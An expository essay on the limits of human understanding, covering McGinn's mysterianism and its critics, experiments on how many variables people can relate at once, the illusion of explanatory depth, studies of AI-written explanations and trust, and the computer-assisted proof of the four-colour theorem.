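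In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) sorts the usual responses into four groups. Some philosophers say that pain is nothing more than a brain process, or the job such a process does. Others accept the link between brain and pain as a basic fact with no explanation. A third group brings in God or a soul, and a fourth denies that conscious experience exists. McGinn rejects all four responses and thinks the link has an ordinary scientific explanation that human beings cannot understand.

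The philosopher Owen Flanagan, who disagreed, called people with this view the "new mysterians". According to Marzeda, Flanagan used the word "mysterian" for anyone who thinks science cannot solve the problem of consciousness. The old mysterians thought the mind was supernatural, which McGinn denies. In *Mysterianism Revisited*, a post on his website, McGinn suggests the name "scientific mysterianism" or, for informal occasions, "badass mysterianism".

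### Closure and property P

McGinn first made his case in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot enable it to grasp the property or understand the theory. Closure does not make a property any less real, since another type of mind might grasp it easily.

A mind that is closed to an explanation can still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines creatures whose ideas are all copies of things they have perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. They could observe that a gas in a sealed container presses harder on the walls as it gets hotter. This happens because its molecules move faster, but the creatures have never seen a molecule and so cannot form the idea of one. They would be puzzled for ever by something that is not mysterious. Dennett later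 asked for an example of a creature that understands a question but not its answer. McGinn's creatures fit that description, but they are hypothetical.

In his 1993 book, he also imagines intelligent beings who cannot conceive of empty space inside an object. They can push a cork into a bottle but have no idea how the cork can shrink, and their philosophers consider this a very deep problem.

McGinn thinks people are in the same position with consciousness. He argues that the brain must have some natural property, which he calls P, that explains why it is conscious. He compares consciousness to life. Living things came from lifeless matter, so there had to be a natural explanation of how, whether or not anyone could find it. He finds it just as implausible that brains produce experience by a miracle or for no reason.

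The claim that people have reached a limit depends on this assumption. If the link between brain and experience is a basic law of nature, it has no explanation that people could fail to understand. Basic laws are not miracles, and physicists accept that explanations stop somewhere. McGinn replies that consciousness appears only where matter has a complicated organisation, and that anything that depends on organisation should have an explanation from the bottom up. This is a good reason to look for P, but it does not prove that P exists.

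### Looking inward and looking at the brain

McGinn concludes that introspection, however careful, will not reveal P. Someone in pain can tell that the pain throbs and is getting worse, but not that it has anything to do with neurons. Aristotle could observe his own sensations as well as anyone, yet he thought they depended on the heart. McGinn later added that people can look at a chair from every side and touch it, whereas introspection gives them only one view of a pain.

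McGinn also has an argument about bats, which find their way by listening to echoes. People cannot know what this is like for the bat. A complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the bat's experiences, and he thinks nobody could understand this explanation without grasping those experiences. So people could not understand the complete theory.

De Léon (1995) replies in *The Limits of Thought and the Mind–Body Problem* that one property may make a brain state conscious while another makes it the particular experience it is. People know what it is like to be conscious, so the bat argument gives no reason to think they couldn't understand the property that makes a state conscious. McGinn himself considers the possibility that people could solve the problem for their own minds but not for those of bats. His argument therefore shows at most that human knowledge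 of consciousness would have gaps, not that people could never understand their own experiences, such as the pain of a stubbed toe.

The other place to look is the brain. A surgeon can see its colour, folds and blood vessels, and its cells under a microscope, but not what the patient is feeling. P might still be visible, so McGinn asks readers to imagine seeing a property in a brain that would explain to them why something hurts. He doubts that anyone can. The senses show things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions, but an experience does not seem to be made up of smaller things in space.

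De Léon cannot imagine such a property either, but he denies that this rules one out. The history of genetics supports him. In 1900 nobody could have described a visible structure that would make it obvious how living things copy their hereditary material. DNA has such a structure. It has two strands, and each chemical unit on one strand pairs with only one kind of unit on the other, so either strand can serve as a template for a new partner. Most people who see a model of DNA quickly understand how the copying could work.

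McGinn could answer that copying a molecule means rearranging matter in space, so a spatial structure was the right kind of thing to explain it, whereas experience is not spatial. But his only basis for saying that experience is not spatial is how it seems in introspection, and he also holds that introspection reveals very little of what experience is.

### What inference can add

Scientists often discover things that nobody can perceive, so McGinn also has to show that they could not infer P from what they observe. He argues that the concepts people introduce to explain their observations are always of the same general kind as the things observed. For example, people arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining a much smaller version of an ordinary object. A smaller version of something in the brain would explain consciousness no better than the original.

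He then drops the similarity requirement and lets scientists introduce whatever best explains their data. He thinks they would still never reach P. A researcher who records electrical signals from neurons can explain them with charged atoms, membranes and signals from other neurons. This explanation does not need to include pain, so it does not need to include the property that explains pain either.

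This is the weakest step in the argument, because physicists regularly introduce properties that are unlike anything people perceive. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals*, gives energy, spin and valence as examples of concepts that scientists did not form by analogy with visible things. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field. The beam split in two, whereas a beam of tiny magnets pointing in all directions would have spread into a continuous band. Physicists now explain the result by the spin of an electron in each atom. Spin resembles rotation in some ways, but the electron is not a turning ball, and measuring its spin along any direction can give only two results. No visible object behaves like this, and physicists needed mathematics to form the concept.

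The example refutes the claim that new concepts must resemble what people perceive. De Léon notes that this claim is close to the view of Hume's that McGinn rejects. McGinn says in the same paper that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from either perception or introspection.

However, his argument about explaining the data survives. Physicists introduced spin to explain physical observations, such as a beam that splits. McGinn argues similarly in *Problems in Philosophy* that magnetism and gravity are also puzzling, but that theories of matter require them, while no developed theory of matter requires consciousness. On this view, physicists would get no closer to P by adding more properties, however strange.

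This is a good answer to Pérez's examples, but it assumes that scientists have only the brain recordings to explain. Scientists can also ask volunteers what they feel during the recordings, and must then explain why certain kinds of brain activity go with certain feelings. McGinn introduced P to explain these correlations.

In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted found that a wire carrying an electric current turns a nearby compass needle. Someone who had studied only currents, or only magnets, would have had no reason to look for a theory that connected them. Ørsted's finding gave physicists a reason, and they eventually explained it with the electromagnetic field. Scientists might likewise introduce a new property to explain why brain activity and experience go together, even if explaining either one alone would not require it. McGinn concludes that studying the brain alone cannot lead to P. He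 may be right, but closure also requires that studying the brain and experience together cannot lead to it.

In a footnote, McGinn says that neither physical concepts nor concepts of experience could ever bridge the gap. But a new concept might belong to neither group. Pérez mentions David Chalmers's proposal that both physical processes and experience rest on information, which is more basic than either. McGinn (1994), in *The Problem of Philosophy*, objects that theories which give one thing a physical and a mental side don't show how the two fit together. This may well be true of every such theory so far, but it does not show that nobody will ever form a better concept. The remaining evidence is the long record of failure, which McGinn himself considers suggestive but not conclusive.

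### Combining parts under laws

In his books and papers of the 1990s, McGinn also proposes a reason why the problem is so hard. He suggests that people understand things by dividing them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. Someone who knows the words and the grammar can understand "The nurse thanked the pilot" without having heard it before, and can see why "The pilot thanked the nurse" means something else. People understand the behaviour of water from its molecules, and geometrical figures from lines and angles, in much the same way. McGinn calls this pattern "combinatorial atomism with lawlike mappings", or CALM.

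McGinn thinks the pattern may come from language. Chomsky had speculated that people can do arithmetic because they can combine words without limit. McGinn adds that the same ability, together with the way people see objects in space, may have made physics possible. If so, people are good at understanding whatever resembles sentences or visible objects, and much worse with anything else.

Consciousness does not seem to fit the pattern. *Mysterianism on the Frontiers of the Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science* (Pavlov, 2024) takes an example from one of McGinn's later books. A person who imagines a red ball can separate its redness from its roundness, but cannot divide the image into neurons. Neuroscientists do use the pattern to explain how the brain detects the edge of a ball. Several cells that each respond to a small spot of light send signals to another cell, which responds to a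 line. This explains how the brain registers the edge, but not why the person experiences seeing it.

McGinn presents the diagnosis as speculation and asks readers only to take it seriously. Pérez objects that even if people understand physics and language in this way, they may understand other things differently.

McGinn's own notes also raise a problem. He says that parts of quantum physics do not fit the pattern, and that Newton's gravity may not either, yet people discovered both theories. He calls gravity a puzzle, meaning that people have an adequate theory but cannot make sense of everything in it. He calls consciousness a mystery, meaning that they cannot even formulate the theory. But if people can discover theories that do not fit the pattern, the poor fit cannot explain why consciousness is a mystery and not merely a puzzle.

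### McGinn's position in 2026

McGinn still holds this view. On 26 June 2026 he verified a summary of it by Robert Lawrence Kuhn, the presenter of the interview series Closer To Truth. Kuhn's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery (Mysterianism)* describes the link between mind and brain as real and entirely natural, but permanently beyond human understanding because of the limits of human thought. McGinn wants scientists to concentrate on neurons and the branches that connect them, since these must be part of the answer, though he cannot see how.

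Much of the summary distinguishes how complicated something is from how hard people find it. McGinn thinks consciousness is fairly simple. Pain and vision appeared early in evolution and many animals have them, while language came late and only humans have it. Yet people understand how words combine into sentences far better than why anything hurts. In 2026 he compared the mystery of consciousness to back pain and the appendix, which also result from how humans happened to evolve.

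An early origin is weak evidence that something is simple. Bacteria were using sunlight to split water more than two billion years ago, and the chemistry is intricate. But McGinn's case for closure does not depend on consciousness being simple. In 1989 he wrote that even much more intelligent descendants would fail to solve the problem if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. According to Pavlov, he later allowed that a large enough change to the human intellect might make the problem solvable.

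McGinn told Kuhn that everyone ignores the most interesting part of his view, which is that the mystery removes the philosophical problem. If consciousness has an ordinary explanation that people cannot grasp, their failure to find it is no reason to believe in souls or to deny that pain exists. But this argument requires only that an explanation exists, so someone who expects scientists to discover P next year can reject souls for the same reason.

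### Having a theory that makes no sense

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People understand part of the world, in one sense, when they have an accurate theory of it. In another sense they understand a theory when they grasp it, whether or not it is true. A historian can have a perfect grasp of Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun and planets circle the Earth, although it is wrong. This gives four possibilities:

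| Can people state the true theory? | Does the theory make sense to them? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Water pours because its molecules slide past one another |
| No, they have a false one | Yes | Ptolemy's astronomy, for those who believed it |
| Yes | No | Quantum mechanics, according to Vlerick and Boudry |
| No | No, even if someone gave it to them | Consciousness, as Vlerick and Boudry read McGinn |

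McGinn claims that people cannot reach the true theory of consciousness, a limit called representational closure. Vlerick and Boudry think his evidence supports only psychological closure. McGinn describes how baffling it is that grey matter should produce experience, but he hardly discusses what neuroscientists have found. He reasons that because no answer seems to make sense, people cannot have the true one. He overlooks the possibility that they could state the true theory and still find it baffling.

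They add that making sense to people is a poor test of a theory. Ptolemy's astronomy made sense to people and was false, while many of the best scientific theories went against common sense when they were new. They claim only that McGinn has not shown that consciousness is beyond human understanding, not that people will explain it or that human understanding has no limits.

The objection works against McGinn's challenge to imagine a visible property that would remove the mystery, because the challenge depends on what people find baffling. It also works against his diagnosis about parts and laws, but not against his argument about inference. If people could not form the concept of P, they could not state a theory that uses it, which would be representational closure. The argument about inference fails because it leaves out the correlations between brain activity and experience.

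### Silver atoms and a worked comparison

Boudry (2017), in *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?*, says that we "understand" the quantum world in one sense but not in another. Stern and Gerlach's silver atoms are an example. An upright magnet splits a beam of these atoms into an "up" beam and a "down" beam, and a physicist blocks the down beam. The remaining atoms go through a magnet turned on its side, which splits them equally into left and right beams. The physicist blocks the left beam and sends the rest through another upright magnet. Half of these atoms come out down, even though they all came from the up beam.

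In the theory, the state "right" is an equal combination of "up" and "down", each with the number 1/√2 attached. Squaring that number gives each result a chance of one half. The same method works at other angles. If the physicist tilts the second magnet by 60 degrees instead of 90, the chance that an up atom leaves in the upper of its two beams is the square of the cosine of 30 degrees, which is three quarters. Anyone who can use a calculator can work this out, and physicists can confirm it by counting atoms in a laboratory.

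It is much harder to say what an atom was like between the magnets. One possibility is that it was either up or down all along, and the sideways magnet changed it. Later experiments on pairs of particles ruled out the versions of this idea in which particles have fixed properties that only nearby events can change. Physicists who agree on every probability still disagree about what is happening. They can state, use and test the theory, even though it does not make sense to many of them. So Vlerick and Boudry are right that a theory can be within human reach even if it does not make sense to us.

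Their bafflement may not even be permanent. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that people once found it just as hard to believe that the Earth moves, or that solid objects are mostly empty space.

Quantum mechanics predicts what the atoms do, but it is not clear that it also explains their behavior. Suppose that neuroscientists had an equally good formula for consciousness that exactly described someone's experience from a recording of their brain. Vlerick and Boudry could call this an accurate theory, while McGinn could say that it was only a very good list of correlations and that people still did not know how the brain produces experience. The comparison with physics does not settle the disagreement, because physicists and philosophers disagree in a similar way about quantum mechanics.

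According to Pavlov, McGinn had not replied to Vlerick and Boudry by 2024, so Pavlov suggested a reply on his behalf. Physicists can accept that space-time is curved without being able to picture it, because calculations and experiments confirm it. Theories of consciousness contradict one another, and nobody knows how to confirm any of them, so people would need a feeling of real insight to recognise the true one. But people who believed Ptolemy's astronomy had this feeling too. If nobody can tell which theory is true, they lack evidence, and a feeling of insight cannot replace it.

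### If someone handed over the answer

In his 1989 paper, McGinn briefly imagines God giving people P "on a plate", although he thinks this is impossible. He expects they would no longer find consciousness mysterious. In 1994 he added that anyone who grasped the true theory would see that it was fully adequate. So for McGinn, people either lack the concept of P or have it and stop being puzzled. The silver atoms suggest a third possibility, that people could have the theory and remain puzzled.

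Suppose a being with a very different mind gave people a book containing the true theory, with equations that connect P to both the activity of neurons and experiences. If the equations were short enough, people could copy them, learn them and calculate with them. It is less clear whether they would then have the concept of P. Physicists learn what spin is largely from its role in equations and experiments, and perhaps people could learn about P in the same way.

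But McGinn's beings who cannot conceive of gaps could also use an equation containing a number that is, unknown to them, the proportion of empty space in a cork. They could calculate exactly how far the cork would shrink and still have no idea why it shrinks. The child who added by the NAND rule was in the same position.

People could also test the theory, at least on themselves. It might predict that stimulating certain cells in a certain rhythm makes a person smell burnt oranges. Volunteers could report whether it did, and sceptics could volunteer to check for themselves. After thousands of successful predictions, people would have good reason to trust the theory as applied to human beings.

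Bats cannot report what they feel. If a rival theory made all the same predictions about people but implied that bats feel nothing, no test on human volunteers could show which theory was right. People might still prefer the theory in the book because it was simpler, much as astronomers accept theories about the insides of stars they will never visit. But people could check some parts of the theory much more directly than others.

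It might take years to find out whether people could understand the theory. A person who understood it could explain why a brain with P must feel pain, and why a small change would turn the pain into an itch. If generations of students learned to make the predictions but none could explain them, this would be some evidence of psychological closure. But the same thing would happen if the book contained only correlations. The being who wrote it might insist that it contained an explanation, but people would be unable to check.

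No one can run this experiment because nobody has the book. It is easier to test whether an explanation can have too many connected parts for a person to hold in mind at once.

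## Reading a graph: how much a person can hold in mind at once

Sugar improves tea for some people and spoils it for others. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one variable (sugar) depends on another (the drinker). In a three-way interaction, that dependence changes with a third variable, and more variables can be added without limit. Interactions are useful for testing how many connected things a person can think about at once, because understanding an interaction requires considering its variables together.

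In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave 30 academics problems of this kind with two to five variables. The participants were used to interpreting such data, but they could not rely on what they already knew because the variables were fictitious. Each problem consisted of bar graphs and an incomplete description. Participants had to complete the description to match the graphs, then say how confident they were.

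Accuracy and confidence both fell as the number of variables rose. Participants were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005) quotes one participant as saying of the four-way problems, "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005) quotes another as saying, "I kept losing information."

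### Sixteen cakes

*Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration* (Du and Sun, 2022) used a version of the task about which cakes people prefer. The cakes were fresh or frozen, chocolate or carrot, iced or plain, and rich or low-fat. The scores below are invented to show what solving such a problem requires.

| | Fresh chocolate | Frozen chocolate | Fresh carrot | Frozen carrot |
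|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich, plain | 6 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Rich, iced | 7 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Low-fat, plain | 6 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Low-fat, iced | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

In the first row, fresh beats frozen by 1 point for chocolate and by 4 points for carrot. Freshness therefore matters 3 points more for carrot cakes, which is a two-way interaction. In the second row it matters only 1 point more. Icing shrinks the gap between the flavours from 3 points to 1, which is a three-way interaction. The four-way problem is to complete this sentence without writing anything down: "Freshness matters more for carrot cakes than for chocolate ones, and icing makes this gap ___ in rich cakes and ___ in low-fat cakes."

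The missing words are "smaller" and "larger", because in low-fat cakes, icing widens the gap from 1 point to 4. The subtractions are easy, but it is hard to remember what each result stands for while working out the next one.

Each new two-valued variable doubles the number of combinations, so three variables need 8 bars, four need 16 and five need 32. The number of subtractions needed to work out the interaction roughly doubles too. A four-way interaction takes eight subtractions for freshness, four for flavour, two for icing and one for fat, or 15 in total. A fifth variable, such as cake size, would bring the total to 31.

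Du and Sun's results suggest that the number of bars is not the main difficulty. They compared four-way problems with problems made of two separate three-way interactions, which have the same number of bars and about as many words. Of 86 students, 63 solved both paired three-way problems, but only 50 solved both four-way problems. The average time rose from 52 seconds to 65. The graphs stayed on the screen throughout, so students did not have to memorise the bars.

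Still, 50 out of 86 is a good result. Each problem had four possible answers, so if everyone had guessed, only about five students would have got both four-way problems right. Most of these students had known little about interactions an hour earlier.

### Relational complexity

The theory behind the 2005 experiment comes from Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*. They argue that a task's difficulty depends on how many things a person must relate at once during its hardest step. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but none is demanding. Choosing a restaurant by price relates two things, the money available and the choice. If the importance of the occasion changes how much money matters, the choice involves three things. If hunger changes this as well, it involves four. They put the limit at about one relation among four things,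 and call it soft because it varies somewhat.

One of the paper's examples comes from the psychologist John Sweller. If five days after the day before yesterday is a Friday, what day is tomorrow? The puzzle is hard even though everyone knows the days of the week, because the parts mean little until they are put together. It becomes easy once someone points out that five days after the day before yesterday is three days from now. So today is Tuesday, and tomorrow is Wednesday.

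Not every problem can be simplified like this, and Halford, Wilson and Phillips give a test for which ones can. Suppose John plays tennis at the school and football at the park, and Mark plays football at the park. All of this information fits in two short lists, one of who plays each game and one of where each game is played. Now suppose Mark also plays football at the school. Someone reading the two updated lists could think that John does too, which is false. Any other pair of lists also loses information, so a person has to consider player, game and place together.

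A limit of about four fits what psychologists have found about memory. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, suggested that people can hold about seven items in mind, but later researchers lowered the estimate. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts it at three to five meaningful items for young adults. Halford, Cowan and Andrews (2007), in *Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge*, propose that memory and reasoning have related limits, with memory limited in the number of items and reasoning in the number of connections between them.

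The exact number is less certain than it looks, partly because it depends on what one counts. The 1998 paper counts the outcome as well as the causes, so a three-way interaction relates four things. Most of Du and Sun's students solved the four-way cake problems, which by that count relate five things (four causes and how much people like the cake).

### Grouping and its price

The main reply to any such limit is that people can learn to treat several items as one, which psychologists call chunking. Someone who has learned to read three binary digits as one ordinary digit can remember 101000100111 as 5047, which is four items instead of twelve. Miller's limit applied to the number of groups, however much each group contained.

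Halford and colleagues accept this and consider it a large part of expertise. Speed relates distance to time, but a driver reads it from a dial as a single number. A physics student can use speed as one item in understanding acceleration, and acceleration as one item in understanding force, without relating more than four things at once. The limit on the number of groups may be fixed, but learning can make each group larger, and nobody knows how large a group can become.

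Experts read graphs in a similar way. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* describes a computer model of an expert reader. The model stores visual patterns, each linked to its meaning. An experienced researcher who sees two lines cross, for example, knows at once that the effect of one variable reverses when the other changes.

The person who draws the graph can also make it easier to read. Boger and Franconeri (2024), in *Reading a graph is like reading a paragraph*, showed people four bars for 15 seconds, giving the heights of two children at ages 10 and 12. One child had shrunk. 44% of people missed this when the graph grouped the bars by age, but nobody missed it when each child's two bars were side by side. Each group had only about 20 people, but the result was similar in a larger test with an equally odd fact about phone batteries, which 58% missed in one arrangement and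 32% in the other. People may therefore miss a connection because of how it is presented.

However, a person who groups several things into one cannot at the same time see how they are related. A speedometer, for example, does not show what would happen to the speed if the distance doubled and the time halved. Similarly, someone who treats the preference for fresh over frozen carrot cake as a single number will see only that icing reduces it from 4 to 3 in rich cakes. They have to go back to the separate scores to see that icing made both cakes more popular, and the frozen one more so.

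Grouping therefore works well when the details inside a group do not matter for the next step. If every interaction matters at once, any grouping leaves out something that the answer depends on. In that case, a rule that covers all the combinations helps.

Suppose a lamp with five switches is lit whenever an odd number of them are up. Flipping any switch changes the lamp, so someone who knows the positions of only four cannot tell whether it is lit. This is a five-way interaction, but a child can understand it because the rule replaces a table of 32 combinations.

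But there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, ways to choose which of the 32 combinations light the lamp. Most of these choices can't be described by a rule much shorter than the full table, because there are far fewer short rules than tables. An electrician with such a lamp could look up whether a given combination lights it but would have no overview of the whole pattern. A mind that could take in all 32 entries at once might do better, though it is not clear what more there would be to understand.

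### Ratings before and after explaining

According to Halford, Wilson and Phillips, a person who can't group the parts of a problem or take them in steps may solve a simpler version instead. They might consider three of the variables and ignore the fourth, and would often still be right. In the graph experiment, people's confidence fell along with their accuracy, so they had some idea they were struggling. With everyday devices, people are worse at noticing what they have left out.

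Rozenblit and Keil studied this in their 2002 experiments on zips and flush toilets. They first taught participants to rate their understanding from 1 to 7, using sample explanations of a crossbow to illustrate low, middling and high ratings. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) reports that participants then rated how well they understood 48 items. For four of these, they wrote step-by-step explanations, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation before rating their understanding again.

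The ratings fell, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49) in two of the original studies, according to Gaviria and Corredor. If the ratings followed a bell curve, someone with an average rating afterwards would have ranked below about 69% of people beforehand. Rozenblit and Keil called the overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People were not overconfident about everything, though. Rozenblit and Keil found little or no drop for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or for procedures and the plots of films, as Wilson notes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*.

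It is less clear why the ratings fall. People may discover particular gaps in what they know, but part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who had tried to explain one thing, such as a zip, also lowered their ratings for unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Failing to explain a zip cannot reveal a gap in anyone's knowledge of snow. According to Wilson, ratings also fell, though by less, in a comparison group that only copied out a text. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another cause, that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works.

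### Explanations written by AI

Rozenblit and Keil's participants gave their first ratings before anyone had explained the devices to them. More recently, researchers have studied how an AI system's explanations affect people's sense of understanding.

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show how AI systems reach their decisions, with and without an explanation written by a language model. The explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding by an estimated 0.35 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43) and their trust by 0.26. For comparison, the average understanding rating was 4.26 for the scenario people found clearest and 3.32 for a harder one. Ratings alone cannot show whether anyone read the charts more accurately, though the explanations may well have helped.

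*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) provides better evidence, because it also measured how well people judged the AI's answers. Participants said whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They gave the lowest marks to the model's reasoning traces, the text it had produced while working towards the answer, and called them helpful only 56.5% of the time. They gave the highest marks to explanations generated separately afterwards, even though these had played no part in reaching the answer. The more convincing the explanations were, the worse people became at noticing wrong answers.

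Chromik and colleagues tested understanding more directly in an experiment that *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises. After reading explanations of an AI model's behaviour, people felt that they understood it but did poorly at predicting the model's decisions in new cases. Dealing with new cases is one of the abilities on Hills's list, so by her standard they had not understood the model.

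The explanations may be at fault, rather than the people. Even a perfect reader would learn nothing about a model from an explanation that does not describe how the model works. To find a limit in the readers, researchers would have to give people explanations known to be correct and complete, allow plenty of time for study, and then test them on new cases.

### More time and a sheet of paper

The graph experiment did use correct information. Graeme Halford drew a bold conclusion from it, telling the University of Queensland that people can conceive of at most four dimensions and so could not understand a five-dimensional world.

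But people can reason about a five-dimensional cube without picturing it, as they do about the tesseract. The five-dimensional cube has 32 corners, one for each combination of five two-valued variables. Five edges meet at every corner, which makes 160 edge ends. Each edge has two ends, so the cube has 80 edges. The same argument gives 192 edges for a six-dimensional cube.

The experiment shows that unaided people, in a short session, cannot relate five unfamiliar variables at once. Halford and his colleagues chose unfamiliar material to stop participants from grouping the variables. This is a sensible way to measure mental capacity, but it removes one of the main ways people come to understand complicated things. A limit on what people can understand in principle would have to remain even with years of practice, paper to write on and the best possible explanation.

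A person with paper can solve the five-way cake problem by doing 31 easy subtractions. They would then have derived the answer, but might still be unable to say in plain words what the last number meant for the cakes. Practice might give them that understanding, as it does for physicists who learn to estimate a quantum result before calculating it, but an hour-long experiment cannot show whether it would.

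Even the weaker limit is serious for people who have to act quickly. Halford gave the example of coordinating fire-fighting, where a worker with too many variables to consider may solve a simpler version of the problem and make the wrong decision. He thought this was most likely under time pressure or when circumstances combine in unusual ways.

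## The four-colour theorem: a proof too long to check by hand

The small capacity of working memory matters less to mathematicians than to fire officers, because mathematicians usually have more time to decide. They can write everything down, spend years on a problem and share the work with colleagues. The length of a proof is harder to get round. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with an argument too long for anyone to read in full.

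The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point may have the same colour. Francis Guthrie suggested the theorem in 1852 after colouring a map of the English counties. Children easily understand the statement, but mathematicians took 124 years to prove it.

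### Kempe's mistake

In 1879 Alfred Kempe, a barrister, published a proof that contained most of the ideas in use today. He supposed that some maps need five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible, so that four colours are enough for every map with fewer. He then tried to show that such a map cannot exist.

Every map has a country with at most five neighbours. If three countries meet at each corner, a formula by Leonhard Euler implies that the average number of neighbours is 6 − 12/F, where F is the number of countries, counting the area around the map as one. This average is below six, so some country has at most five.

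We shrink that country to a point. The remaining map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. We colour it and then put the country back. If the country has three neighbours or fewer, a colour is left over. If it has four, they may be red, green, blue and yellow, in clockwise order. In that case, we mark the red neighbour and every country that can be reached from it by crossing only red and blue countries. If the blue neighbour is not marked, we swap red and blue in all the marked countries. The red neighbour turns blue, no two adjacent countries share a colour, and red is free for the restored country. If the blue neighbour is marked, a chain of red and blue countries joins it to the red one. Together with the restored country, this chain forms a ring that separates the green neighbour from the yellow one. We can therefore free green by swapping green and yellow, starting from the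 green neighbour, without changing the yellow one.

Kempe's mistake was to use two swaps for a country with five neighbours, because the first swap can break the ring that the second depends on. Percy Heawood found the error eleven years later and was at first reluctant to report it, partly because Kempe's method was so elegant, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026).

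### Unavoidable and reducible

Appel and Haken replaced the troublesome country with a long list of larger arrangements, called configurations. The list had to be unavoidable, meaning that any smallest five-colour map would contain at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be reducible, meaning that no smallest five-colour map could contain it. Kempe's argument above, for example, shows that a country with four neighbours is reducible. An unavoidable list of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest five-colour map would have to contain a configuration that it cannot contain, so no such map exists.

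To find unavoidable lists, mathematicians use a method of Heinrich Heesch's called discharging. Give each country a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. The charges always add up to 12. Kempe had dealt with countries that have fewer than five neighbours, so only those with exactly five start with a positive charge. In an example that Appel and Haken give, each of these sends a fifth of a unit to every neighbour that itself has seven or more neighbours. The total is still 12, so some country must end up positive:

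- A country with five neighbours stays positive only if it kept some of its charge, so at least one of its neighbours has just five or six neighbours.
- A country with six neighbours starts at zero and receives nothing.
- A country with seven starts at −1 and needs at least six gifts. Two of the six givers must then be next to each other, and both have five neighbours.
- A country with eight starts at −2 and can receive at most 8/5, and countries with more neighbours do even worse.

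So the map must contain a country with five neighbours beside another with five or six. These two configurations form an unavoidable list, but neither is reducible. Appel and Haken changed their rules for moving charge about 500 times, and examined some 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, before they had a list in which every configuration was reducible.

Appel and Haken left the proofs of reducibility to computers, which took 1,200 hours. The final list had 1,482 configurations. A ring of countries surrounds each one, and the program must check every colouring of the ring. The journal's referees checked the discharging from Appel and Haken's notes, but ran a separate program to check reducibility.

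In 1997 a new proof cut the list to 633. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues explain in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014) that they still relied on a computer for two steps. The largest rings have 14 countries, and Georges Gonthier, in *Formal Proof* (2008), puts the number of cases for a ring of this size at about 20 million. Someone who checked one case a second, sixteen hours a day, would need almost a year for one such configuration and about 130 years for all 137 of them in the 1997 list.

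Gonthier did not consider rerunning the code good evidence, because a programmer's mistake gives the same wrong answer every time. In 2000 he and his colleagues set out to prove formally that part of the 1997 code did what it should. They succeeded, but then had to ask whether they had correctly described what it should do. To settle this, they formalised the whole theorem, finishing in 2005. They proved once that whenever a certain procedure returns "reducible", the configuration really is reducible, and then had the proof checker run the procedure, so they did not need to write out the 20 million cases.

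The work also taught them some mathematics. Having to spell out every step made them look for symmetries and simplifications, and they found a new way to define what makes a map flat. Gonthier thought this might be the most promising thing about formal proof. However, the work clarified the proof's tools without finding a reason that could replace the list of 633 configurations.

### An overview without the steps

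The main idea of the four-colour theorem's proof fits on a page, but no one could work through all the cases. With other long proofs, readers can often verify each line and still miss the main idea. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, use a distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can go through its steps, and globally surveyable if a person can grasp why those steps would be enough. In these terms, the four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable.

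The overview explains why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem, but not why such a list exists. The only known answer is that people searched and found one. Nobody can rebuild the proof from the overview, whereas anyone who remembers the idea of Euclid's proof about primes can rebuild the rest. Robin Thomas, who co-wrote the 1997 proof, wrote a year later in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the theorem is "not yet fully understood".

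An even longer proof has since helped mathematicians understand the theorem a little better. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200 configurations, thirteen times as many as the 1997 proof, but no human needs to look at them. It uses a computer wherever the program is easier to understand than the same analysis done by hand, so readers can follow the reasoning behind the program and leave only its execution to the machine. Earlier proofs showed that every map contains at least one place where it can be simplified. The new proof shows that such places occur almost everywhere, even in large regions where each country has exactly six neighbours. This result also gives a much faster way to colour maps.

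### Proof or experiment

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that Appel and Haken had changed what mathematics is. People had expected a proof to be convincing, surveyable (a person could check all of it), and possible in principle to write out formally. This proof was not surveyable. Anyone who accepts it has to believe that the computers worked properly, which is a belief about physical objects, like a chemist's belief that a balance is accurate. Tymoczko concluded that running the program was a kind of experiment, and that the four-colour theorem was the first theorem people knew from experience and not by reasoning alone.

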